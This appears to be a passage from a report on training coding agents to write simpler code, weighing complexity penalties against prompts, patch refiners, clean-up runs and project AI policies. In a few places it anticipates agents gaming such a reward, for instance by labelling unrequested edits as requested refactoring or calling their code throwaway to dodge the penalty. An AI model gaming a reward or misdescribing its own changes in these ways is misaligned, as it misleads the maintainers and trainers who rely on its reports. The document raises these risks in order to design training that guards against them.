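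Exempting requested refactoring addresses part of that gap. The exemption has practical value because Zhong and colleagues' trained model sometimes skipped requested edits. It should depend on what the user requested, not on how the agent describes its own change, or agents will learn to label unrequested changes as refactoring. If nobody has asked for a refactoring, the agent can finish the task and suggest one separately. The maintainer can then decide, since they have a better idea of how many changes are coming.

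Using several measures makes gaming harder. For example, splitting get_port lowers the complexity of each function but raises the token count. The measures have to cover different things, however. When Chapados and colleagues gave agents feedback only on test coverage, erosion on SlopCodeBench rose by 0.057 on average. Adding rewards together can also disrupt training. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, training on the sum of a format reward and a test reward cut one model's pass rate on the HumanEval benchmark from 65.2% to 47.6%. Summing four rewards gave 57.3%, and introducing the same four in stages gave up to 64.6%. That model writes code differently from most coding agents, though, and summing five rewards slightly improved a conventional model's pass rate. It may be safer to require a patch to pass the tests, then reward it only if it improves one measure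 without worsening the others.

Human reviewers are the best check on the other three remedies, because complexity scores are only weakly related to how well people understand code. But reviewers are too slow and inconsistent to score every attempt, so a laboratory could have them judge a sample of patches at several stages of training, without telling them which version of the agent wrote each one. If about 68% of patches are acceptable at the start, comparing 100 patches from each of two stages would reliably detect a drop of about 18 percentage points, and comparing 400 from each would detect a drop of about 9. If the automatic score rises while the reviewers' acceptance rate falls, the laboratory should stop training on that score.

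## How far do instructions and clean-up go without retraining?

Training against a complexity score carries all of these risks, so it matters how much people can do with existing agents. Prompts help somewhat. In Zhu, Lim and Kan's tests, an instruction to preserve existing code cut excess editing by a third. In SlopCodeBench, prompts about code quality made programs cleaner but barely slowed their decline in quality. A team can also shrink each patch after the agent finishes, have the agent tidy the code regularly, or refuse changes that take too long to review.

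### Shrinking a finished patch

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared patches from 28 repair systems with the developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified, counting only the tasks each system had solved. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers. The median system changed 122% more lines, edited 13% more files and added 44% more cyclomatic complexity, though six systems added less complexity than the developers.

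These percentages can make the typical patch look worse than it is, because they average the ratio of each patch to its reference patch. If an agent matches the developers on nine tasks and changes 22 lines instead of 2 on the tenth, it averages 100% more lines. The percentages also include tests and scripts for reproducing bugs. In the four systems whose patches averaged more than 11 times the developers' size, the patches for at least 79% of the solved tasks included such files.

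Some design choices went with larger patches:

| Systems compared | Extra lines changed |
|---|---|
| Revise the patch repeatedly / do not | 406% / 96% |
| Twelve that solve the most tasks / the fewest | 223% / 118% |
| See a fixed window of code / code organized by its structure | 300% / 73% |
| Have an explicit instruction to keep patches small / have no such instruction | 209% / 191% |

Typical patches differ less than these averages suggest. If we pick one random patch from a system that revises repeatedly and one from a system that doesn't, the first is larger only about 60% of the time. The last row doesn't show that instructions are useless, because a designer may have added the instruction after finding that the system's patches were too big. Zhu, Lim and Kan's controlled test is better evidence of whether instructions work.

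Luo and colleagues' remedy, RECAP, adds a step after the coding agent without changing the agent itself. RECAP collects the issue, the relevant code and the finished patch. If the patch passes a filter, a separate model called the refiner, which has 27 billion parameters, rewrites it. In one example, the refiner replaced four nearly identical if-blocks, which handled four connection settings, with one loop.

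The refiner learned from 5,540 examples. In most, a language model had bloated a concise developer patch, and the refiner had to recover the original. Some examples were already concise, so that it would learn when to change nothing. In a second stage, it learned to prefer the developers' patches to its own larger attempts.

The table adds up the results for four coding agents on 500 tasks each. The filter can send every patch to the refiner, use a language model to judge which patches are safe to refine, or keep a refined patch only if it passes the tests.

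| Version of the patch | Tasks solved, of 2,000 | Lines changed, compared with developers | Added complexity, compared with developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,300 | +242% | +56% |
| Shortened by Claude 4.5 Sonnet from a prompt | 1,158 | +18% | −6% |
| RECAP, every patch | 1,328 | +4% | −16% |
| RECAP, a model chooses | 1,333 | +10% | −11% |
| RECAP, the tests choose | 1,415 | +19% | −2% |

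The last row is too favourable because it uses the same tests to choose between the two patches and to score the result, so a task counts as solved if either version passes. A team would have to rely on its own tests, which would let some broken patches through.

When RECAP refined every patch, it broke 93 of the 1,300 working fixes and repaired 121 of the 700 failed ones. That is a net gain of 28, but a user whose fix already worked had about a 7% chance of losing it. Some of the repairs may have come from having a second model attempt the problem. Overall, the refined patches added about 40% fewer lines than the developers' patches. Some of the missing lines may have handled cases that no test covers, as the check for negative amounts does in the money-transfer example.

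Safe clean-up still required training the model that refines the patches, though not the coding agent. Patches refined by the same 27-billion-parameter model without that training solved 128 fewer tasks than the originals, and those refined by the much stronger Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 142 fewer. Neither setup kept the original patch when the tests failed. Luo and colleagues call RECAP lightweight but report no running time or price. Every refined patch needs at least one more model call, and two of the three modes also need a judge or a test run. Patches from a smaller refiner with 4 billion parameters solved 17 fewer tasks than the originals and were still 46% larger than the developers'.

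### Instructions kept in the repository

Many teams keep standing instructions for agents in files such as AGENTS.md, which an agent can read at the start of each session. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used 441 private repositories at 27 companies to build RAMP, a four-level scale of such files. Level 1 repositories have no such files. Level 2 adds written rules, settings or coding standards, Level 3 adds named agents and reusable commands, and Level 4 adds workflows that coordinate several agents. Two-thirds of the repositories were at Level 1.

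Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied complexity in a separate group of open-source projects that had adopted agents, using difference-in-differences, as He and colleagues did for Cursor. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, cognitive complexity rose by 53% in the 214 without committed instructions and by 27% in the 182 with them. Warnings from a code checker rose by 24% without instructions and 14% with them. Lines added per month rose more in the projects with instructions (69% against 48%), so those projects didn't limit complexity by writing less.

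The gap in complexity is less certain than the two percentages suggest. It is 0.187 on the analysis's logarithmic scale, with a standard error of about 0.14 if we treat the two estimates as independent, so it could be due to chance.

Team discipline could also explain part of it. A team that writes down its coding standards may review the agent's changes more strictly and send back the bloated ones, which would limit complexity even if the agent ignored the file. The projects with instructions were also busier, with a median of 389 pull requests compared with 87 for those without. Difference-in-differences removes constant differences between projects, but not differences in how teams respond to having an agent. The teams with instructions may also have used better models.

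The timing makes it even harder to attribute the gap to the instruction files. Only 3.8% of the projects with instructions in this group had committed any before the month they adopted an agent, so most of the files could not have shaped the agent's first changes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that some teams wrote instructions because quality had dropped, which would make the true benefit larger than the measured gap. But teams whose code was already well maintained may have had more time to write instructions, which would make the true benefit smaller.

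Experiments on instruction files are less encouraging, though they measured task success, not complexity. *Everything but the Software* (Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, 2026) summarizes tests by Gloaguen and colleagues on two benchmarks. Files written by a language model raised the cost of running the agent by 20% and 23%, and success fell slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance. Files written by developers did better than model-written ones on one of the benchmarks. Researchers could test whether instructions limit complexity by giving the same file to a random half of a group of similar projects.

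### Paying an agent to tidy up

Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin tested regular clean-up in their own experiment. It grew out of a software project in which Servera Bondroit's agents closed 47 issues in five days and passed their checks, but Servera Bondroit could not sign in to the new version of the application because it lacked some of the required account and staff records. Tidier code would not have fixed that, so the two studied the narrower question of what each feature leaves behind for the next one.

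Three models built the same small Python package, one feature at a time. After ten features, they received a change request they had not seen before. Each model did 21 runs under each of five ways of working, for 315 runs in total. In the clean-up condition, the agent had up to 15 minutes after every feature to refactor, add tests and write a short design note. A refactoring was kept only if the tests still passed.

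The table compares runs without and with clean-up. Costs are averages over the runs with complete billing.

| Model | Functions with complexity above 10 | Cost of ten features | Cost of the later change | Later change succeeded, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 1.1% → 0% | $0.55 → $1.15 | $0.11 → $0.12 | 21 → 21 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.3% → 0% | $1.13 → $2.53 | $0.27 → $0.31 | 6 → 8 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 3.4% → 0% | $1.56 → $2.87 | $0.39 → $0.38 | 19 → 17 |

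Clean-up left no function above the complexity limit, but it roughly doubled the cost of building the package and did not consistently make the later change cheaper. With GPT 6.1 Sol, clean-up cost an extra $1.31 and saved just under a cent on the later change, so it would take about 150 such changes to recover the cost. With the other two models, the later change cost slightly more after clean-up. GPT 6.1 Sol's success counts are hard to compare because 16 of its 21 runs without clean-up had never completed the ninth feature, and so had less to preserve, and because the outcome of one run with clean-up is unknown.

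The experiment measured only the agents' cost. At $80 an hour, $1.31 pays for about a minute of a developer's time. The clean-up would be worth the money if it saved one maintainer two minutes of reading, but no person worked on the code in this study.

For Gemini 4 Argon, a review without edits looked better than clean-up. When an agent reviewed each feature and left a note but could not edit the code, the later change succeeded in 16 of 21 runs, compared with 8 after clean-up. The study made many such comparisons, though, and after a correction for eight of them this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.22). The usual failure involved a supposedly read-only view of the data that blocked the existing methods for changing data but not the new ones. Code can have this fault and still be simple by every measure in the table.

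In all 315 runs, agents built the same small program from scratch. Even without clean-up, very few functions were complex, so there was little to tidy. Every run also had protected tests and discarded failed changes, and only one ended with a previously working feature broken. In an old project with many tangled functions, clean-up could help more, or the agent could break more while attempting it.

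### Making the submitter do more of the work

Projects can also change what they accept. Contributors to open-source projects used to spend longer writing a change than maintainers spent reviewing it. The note-taking app Joplin temporarily stopped taking pull requests from newcomers because AI-generated code had reversed this, according to its announcement, *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*. Most projects have chosen milder rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies on AI contributions and found that 83% permit or encourage AI-written code, while 15% forbid it. About two-thirds require a person to be closely involved, for instance by reviewing and testing the change before submitting it.

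The policy of LLVM, a compiler project, comes closest to counting the work a change creates for other people. A contribution must be worth more to the project than the time needed to review it, and its author must be able to answer questions about it. If a maintainer objects, the policy recommends making the change smaller, simpler or more useful. The maintainers make the final decision because LLVM considers these factors impossible to weigh objectively.

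Some projects set numeric thresholds. Graphite's *AI contribution policy*, for a graphics editor, lets contributors copy in snippets from AI chat tools only if the snippets are under 40 lines. Hora and colleagues quote a limit of three open pull requests per contributor at the coding tool Kilo Code, and a rule at the website builder Docusaurus that large changes need approval before submission. They also quote the game engine Godot's policy of presuming that a change of under 15 lines is trivial. The long version of get_port, with a diff size of 14, would fall below that threshold. The Rust Project, which develops the programming language, instead treats a change as trivial if there is essentially only one way to write it. By that definition, neither version of get_port is trivial, because the function could be written either way.

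Requiring an explanation can reveal needless code that a size limit misses. To justify the None checks in get_port, the submitter would have to find out whether any caller passes None. This works only if the submitter writes the explanation themselves. LLVM strongly recommends that people write their own descriptions, and 28% of the policies in Hora and colleagues' study forbid AI-written comments and discussion. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. When an AI tool has found and fixed a bug, the tool must state what it could not build or test, so that maintainers don't have to find this out themselves.

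Someone still has to enforce the rules. The Rust Project's draft policy, *Proposal*, would let reviewers reject burdensome pull requests without a lengthy justification. In announcing a later policy, *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026), the project admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent and that in practice "anything goes, as long as it's not obviously horrible". According to the news site It's FOSS, the new policy requires contributors to arrange AI-written code with a reviewer in advance and test it fully, and both sides must understand it.

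These rules probably save reviewers time, but nobody has measured whether they make the merged code simpler. They may also drive away good contributors. Companies can adopt similar rules. An engineer described one to Chen and Stratton that requires a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code, but it adds to the reviewer's work instead of the submitter's.

### What training would add

| Approach | Cost | Durability | Who must act |
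|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A few pages of text, plus the tokens to read them | Lasts as long as someone keeps them current | Each user or project |
| Shrinking each patch | At least one extra model call per patch, after training a refiner | One refiner can serve several agents, but has to run every time | The tool's maker or the team |
| Regular clean-up | About twice the agent's usual cost in the one experiment | Needs repeating as the code grows | The team |
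| Project rules | Submitters' time, plus maintainers' time for enforcement | Half of the dedicated AI policy files have already changed | Maintainers and submitters |
| Training | A training run, plus people to check for gaming | Applies to every task, until a new model replaces the old one | The model's developer |

In Ke and colleagues' tests on small bugs, training helped much more than a prompt, but nobody has made the same comparison on whole repositories. Luo and colleagues did test two models trained to make small edits, PRepair and AdaPatcher, on whole repositories. These solved between 49 and 102 fewer tasks than the agents whose patches RECAP refined. But both are small models built for single functions, so these results are weak evidence of what the same training would do for a strong agent.

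Training would help most where nobody takes any of the other steps. In the RAMP study, 294 of the 441 company repositories and 236 of the 509 open-source projects had no committed instructions. Their maintainers would get simpler changes without having to ask. A team that already has good instructions and reviews carefully could gain much less, and it can change a written rule more easily than a trained habit. A fair trial of a trained agent would therefore compare it with the original agent given a good prompt and a refiner, and have people review and modify the code from both.

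## Does the cost remain if agents do the maintenance?

The case for training agents to write simpler code so far depends on people reading that code later. If agents maintain the code instead, and do it cheaply, a complexity penalty could make them slightly worse at their tasks for the sake of people who no longer read the code.

### The case against paying for readability

In *Clean Code is Good For AIs, Too*, the programmer Dave Thomas describes writing a style guide for an AI assistant and wondering what the point was of "optimizing my code for my readability" when an AI would do most of the work on it. Norton (2026), in *What does "Good Code" even mean now?*, argues that agents are shifting the emphasis from readable code to observable systems, whose logs and measurements show what the systems are doing while they run.

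Some coding rules also exist because of human weaknesses. Programmers avoid duplicated code largely because someone who updates one copy may forget the others, but an agent can search for every copy and change them all.

In Shore's model, if agents cut the yearly upkeep of a month's worth of code from 5 days of the team's time to half a day, the most code the team could maintain would rise from 50 months' worth to 500. Even if needless complexity then doubled the upkeep, the team could still maintain 250 months' worth.

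There is some evidence that agents can do maintenance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 the company's model Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. In another case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This would normally take two to three days.

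Rewriting from scratch takes the argument further, because a team that regenerates its program every year doesn't have to live with a bad structure for long. It can also wait for better models to do the rewriting. In an interview with Simon Willison, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic's Claude Code team said people overlook that "a codebase is a spec", and perhaps the only one a team has. With good tests, a team can derive new versions from it, as Anthropic did when it rewrote Bun, the software that runs Claude Code, in Rust. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports a similar case from a meeting where speakers stayed anonymous. One group had reproduced the behaviour of a COBOL compiler in 70,000 lines of Rust in three days.

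In some projects, people still do most of the maintenance. Fortune (2026) noted in January that many software companies reported much smaller shares of AI-written code than the leading laboratories did. In the open-source projects covered by *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, people made most of the later changes to agents' code. But a penalty trained into a model today will affect code that stays in use for years, so the objection needs an answer even if it fits the future better than the present.

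### What a rewrite can lose

Both rewrites reproduced the behaviour of a program that already worked, so the developers could compare the new behaviour with the old. Reproducing behaviour also limits how much complexity a rewrite can remove. An agent that translates the long version of get_port into Rust can merge its five paths, but it may not be able to tell whether some caller relies on getting 8080 when the settings are None. To be safe, it has to keep that rule, even if it was an accident.

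*Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, an essay by a developer who reviews changes to a million-line project, gives other reasons to keep existing code. One is Hyrum's Law, which holds that once a program has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have someone who depends on it. A rewrite that changes the order of items in a file can break another company's software, even if the documentation never promised that order. The old code has also survived review and real use, even if an agent wrote it, while the new code is unproven. And if a developer spent a week steering an agent to exactly the right behaviour, a rewrite six months later may discard the decisions made during that week.

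Better tests and written requirements weaken all of these points, and a team with both could probably regenerate a small service safely. For a large program, the team has to trust its tests almost completely, because someone who reads 500 lines an hour would need 140 hours to review a 70,000-line rewrite.

### Does messy code cost agents anything?

Another reply is that complexity causes agents to use more tokens and make mistakes. Priyansh Trivedi and Olivier Schmitt tested this in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* They built six pairs of repositories. The repositories in each pair behave the same way but differ in cognitive complexity and in the number of warnings from the analyzer SonarQube. For three pairs, agents made clean code worse, for instance by duplicating logic and adding dead code. For the other three, agents started with the messier code and fixed the warnings.

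Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. The task descriptions named no files or functions, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. The table compares the cleaner versions with the messier ones.

| Tasks | Number | Hidden tests passed (points) | Input tokens | Returns to files already edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one very complicated function or class | 13 | +0.1 | +1.8% | −20.2% |
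| Across several modules | 14 | −2.6 | −10.7% | −50.8% |
| Control tasks, where the code is the same | 6 | 0.0 | +3.8% | −75.0% |
| All | 33 | −0.9 | −7.1% | −33.8% |

The agent was no more successful on cleaner code, passing 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner versions and 92.1% on the messier ones. The saving in tokens is small and inconsistent. Excluding the control tasks, the agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner version in 16 tasks and more in 11, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 44% of the time. The drop in returns to edited files is more convincing because it occurred in all six pairs, although the control figure comes from just three returns.

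Two of the tasks suggest that cleaner code helps an agent when the clean-up replaces complicated code, but not when it only adds helpers around it. In a library for Java bytecode, the clean-up had replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that call named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In a program called Genie, the clean-up had added helpers around some complicated code but left that code in place, and the agent used 8% more input tokens.

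Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube and would benefit from evidence that clean code helps agents. This makes their finding that clean code had no effect on agents' success more credible. However, they tested only one model on single tasks and did not check whether the model's changes broke tests unrelated to the task.

*The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026) reports a much larger saving in an extreme case. Its author, who works at the consultancy Thoughtworks, had agents write an application of about 150,000 lines, almost none of which the author read. All the code for storing and retrieving data ended up in one file of 17,155 lines, which Claude refactored in 15 steps. To measure the effect, the author had a fresh agent make the same small change before the refactoring and again after the steps, discarding the change each time.

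Input tokens per change fell from 159,564 to 27,360 (83%), although the amount of data-access code fell by only 3%. About 60% of the reduction came from the last step, which split the largest remaining file by subject so the agent could read only the part it needed. Each measurement came from a single run, and the token counts are estimates. But the nearly sixfold difference is larger than the typical variation Trivedi and Schmitt found between identical runs, where the highest token count in ten runs was about 2.5 times the lowest.

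Even this saving is worth only 40 cents per change at $3 per million input tokens, which would pay for 18 seconds of a developer's time at $80 an hour. The refactoring used at most five million tokens, so 38 similar changes would save at least as many tokens as it used. Trivedi and Schmitt report that an average task on SWE-bench Verified uses four million tokens, so their 7.1% saving would be worth about 85 cents per task before any discount for cached text.

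CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth score, reports a bigger effect with a small open model. On Java code that scored below 8, an agent used around 120% more output tokens than on nearly perfect code. But the task was to refactor the code, and worse code needs more refactoring.

The evidence that complexity causes agents to make mistakes is also weak. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* found that agents do worse when building on agent-written code, but complexity scores did not explain which tasks failed. So if no person ever had to understand a program, the effect of complexity on agents would justify only a very small penalty.

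The Thoughtworks experiment gives one reason not to rely on agents to clean up code unprompted. The author's workflow already included a refactoring step, but it never led Claude to fix the huge file. The author noticed the problem when an edit to line 4,000 scrolled past. Claude then needed detailed direction, and it skipped the most valuable step on its first attempt.

### What Anthropic's staff think of Claude's code

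Anthropic is already close to the situation the objection describes. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. *When AI builds itself* still defines good code as code that works and that human engineers can understand and build on.

Anthropic's staff had not reached full consensus on the second requirement. Many believed Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and "roughly at parity" by mid-2026, and the company expected it to be better within the year. A highlighted sentence in the same article repeats the claim of parity but omits the disagreement. The article gives no measurements of readability, and code as good as a colleague's can still be needlessly complex.

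Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's code, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

O'Reilly reports that Anthropic still expects engineers to understand every line an agent writes, at least for now. Anthropic's Cat Wu said this is the only way to prevent unknown security vulnerabilities and respond quickly to incidents. The two statements are compatible, since an engineer can understand each line of one change without knowing the whole program. But reading every line takes time, and according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), its customers say many pull requests are only skimmed.

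Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* reports that writing code, writing tests and refactoring rarely slow the Claude Code team down any more, while verification, review and security do. Simpler changes would save time on the tasks that now slow the team down.

### Responsibility and oversight

People remain responsible when software fails, even if they haven't read the code, and someone has to find out what went wrong. In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Orosz (2026) links daily use of agents to more outages and quality problems. One Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

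Agents can help here too, as the two-hour diagnosis of the crashing jobs shows. Anthropic's engineers and researchers said in a company survey that they used Claude most often to fix errors and learn about the code. But an agent's explanation can be wrong, and an outage can cut off access to the agent. In either case, people need to be able to read the code. In *CodeHealth as a Prerequisite and Compass for Coding Agents*, Borg expects people to keep reading code "when it matters most".

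Oversight also includes checking whether a program does what its owners want before anything fails. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Position*, define how verifiable an agent's work is as

*V* = E[*A*(*s*, *y*)]

where *s* is a person's verdict on the work, *y* is the correct verdict, *A* measures their agreement and E is the average over many pieces of work. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are faulty. A reviewer who approves everything unread is right 90 times, so *V* is 0.90. One who catches 8 of the faults and wrongly rejects 4 good changes is right 94 times, so *V* is 0.94. The two scores are close, although the first reviewer provides no oversight at all. The share of faults that reviewers catch in a fixed time would be a more useful measure.

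Automatic checks can replace only part of this reading. Wang and colleagues point out that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. A second agent can review the first one's work, but Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

People most need to inspect code when agents write the programs that train or monitor other agents. *When AI builds itself* warns that rare cases of misalignment, in which models behave in ways people didn't intend, could compound as models build their successors. If people can't follow the code, they have to trust the systems they are supposed to be checking. Needless branches leave them less time to find faulty lines, though simplicity alone doesn't make oversight reliable, since even a plain line can be wrong.

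### How large should the penalty be?

How much this matters depends on whether people will read the code often, only in an emergency or never. Suppose some needless code delays a person by 3 minutes per reading and costs an agent 5 cents. The expected cost is then

(readings by people) × 3 × (wage + outage cost per minute) + (readings by agents) × $0.05

All the figures in the table are invented, including the wage of $80 an hour. The last column is the penalty weight *β*, which is set at 0.5 for code that people read often and scaled by cost for the rest.

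| Code | Readings by people | Readings by agents | Outage cost per minute | Expected cost | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read often | 20 | 100 | $0 | $85 | 0.5 |
| Emergencies only, payment system | 0.1 | 100 | $500 | $155 | 0.91 |
| Emergencies only, internal tool | 0.1 | 100 | $10 | $8.40 | 0.05 |
| Throwaway script | 0 | 2 | $0 | $0.10 | 0.0006 |

For code that people read often, the penalty should cover anything that takes up reading time. For a throwaway script it can be zero.

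No single weight is right for all code that people read only in an emergency. In the payment system, a one-in-ten chance of one urgent reading outweighs 20 ordinary readings elsewhere. The penalty there should fall mainly on code that hides faults, such as the first None check in the long get_port, and should exempt useful log messages, which provide the observability that Norton wants. Because the weight there is so high, penalizing only complexity beyond that of the reference patch is especially important.

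The agent shouldn't choose the category, because training would reward it for calling its code throwaway. The user usually knows whether a script will be used for only one afternoon. Maintainers know which parts of a project people read, and can mark those folders in a file such as AGENTS.md. Whoever runs the service knows how serious an outage would be. During training, a laboratory could put this information in the task description and set the weight to match, so one model learns to handle all three cases.

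These labels can go out of date, as when a script written for one afternoon becomes part of a nightly job. If a project starts to rely on a throwaway script, its maintainers should relabel the script and have an agent simplify it while it is still small. If code has no label, it is safer to assume that people will read it.
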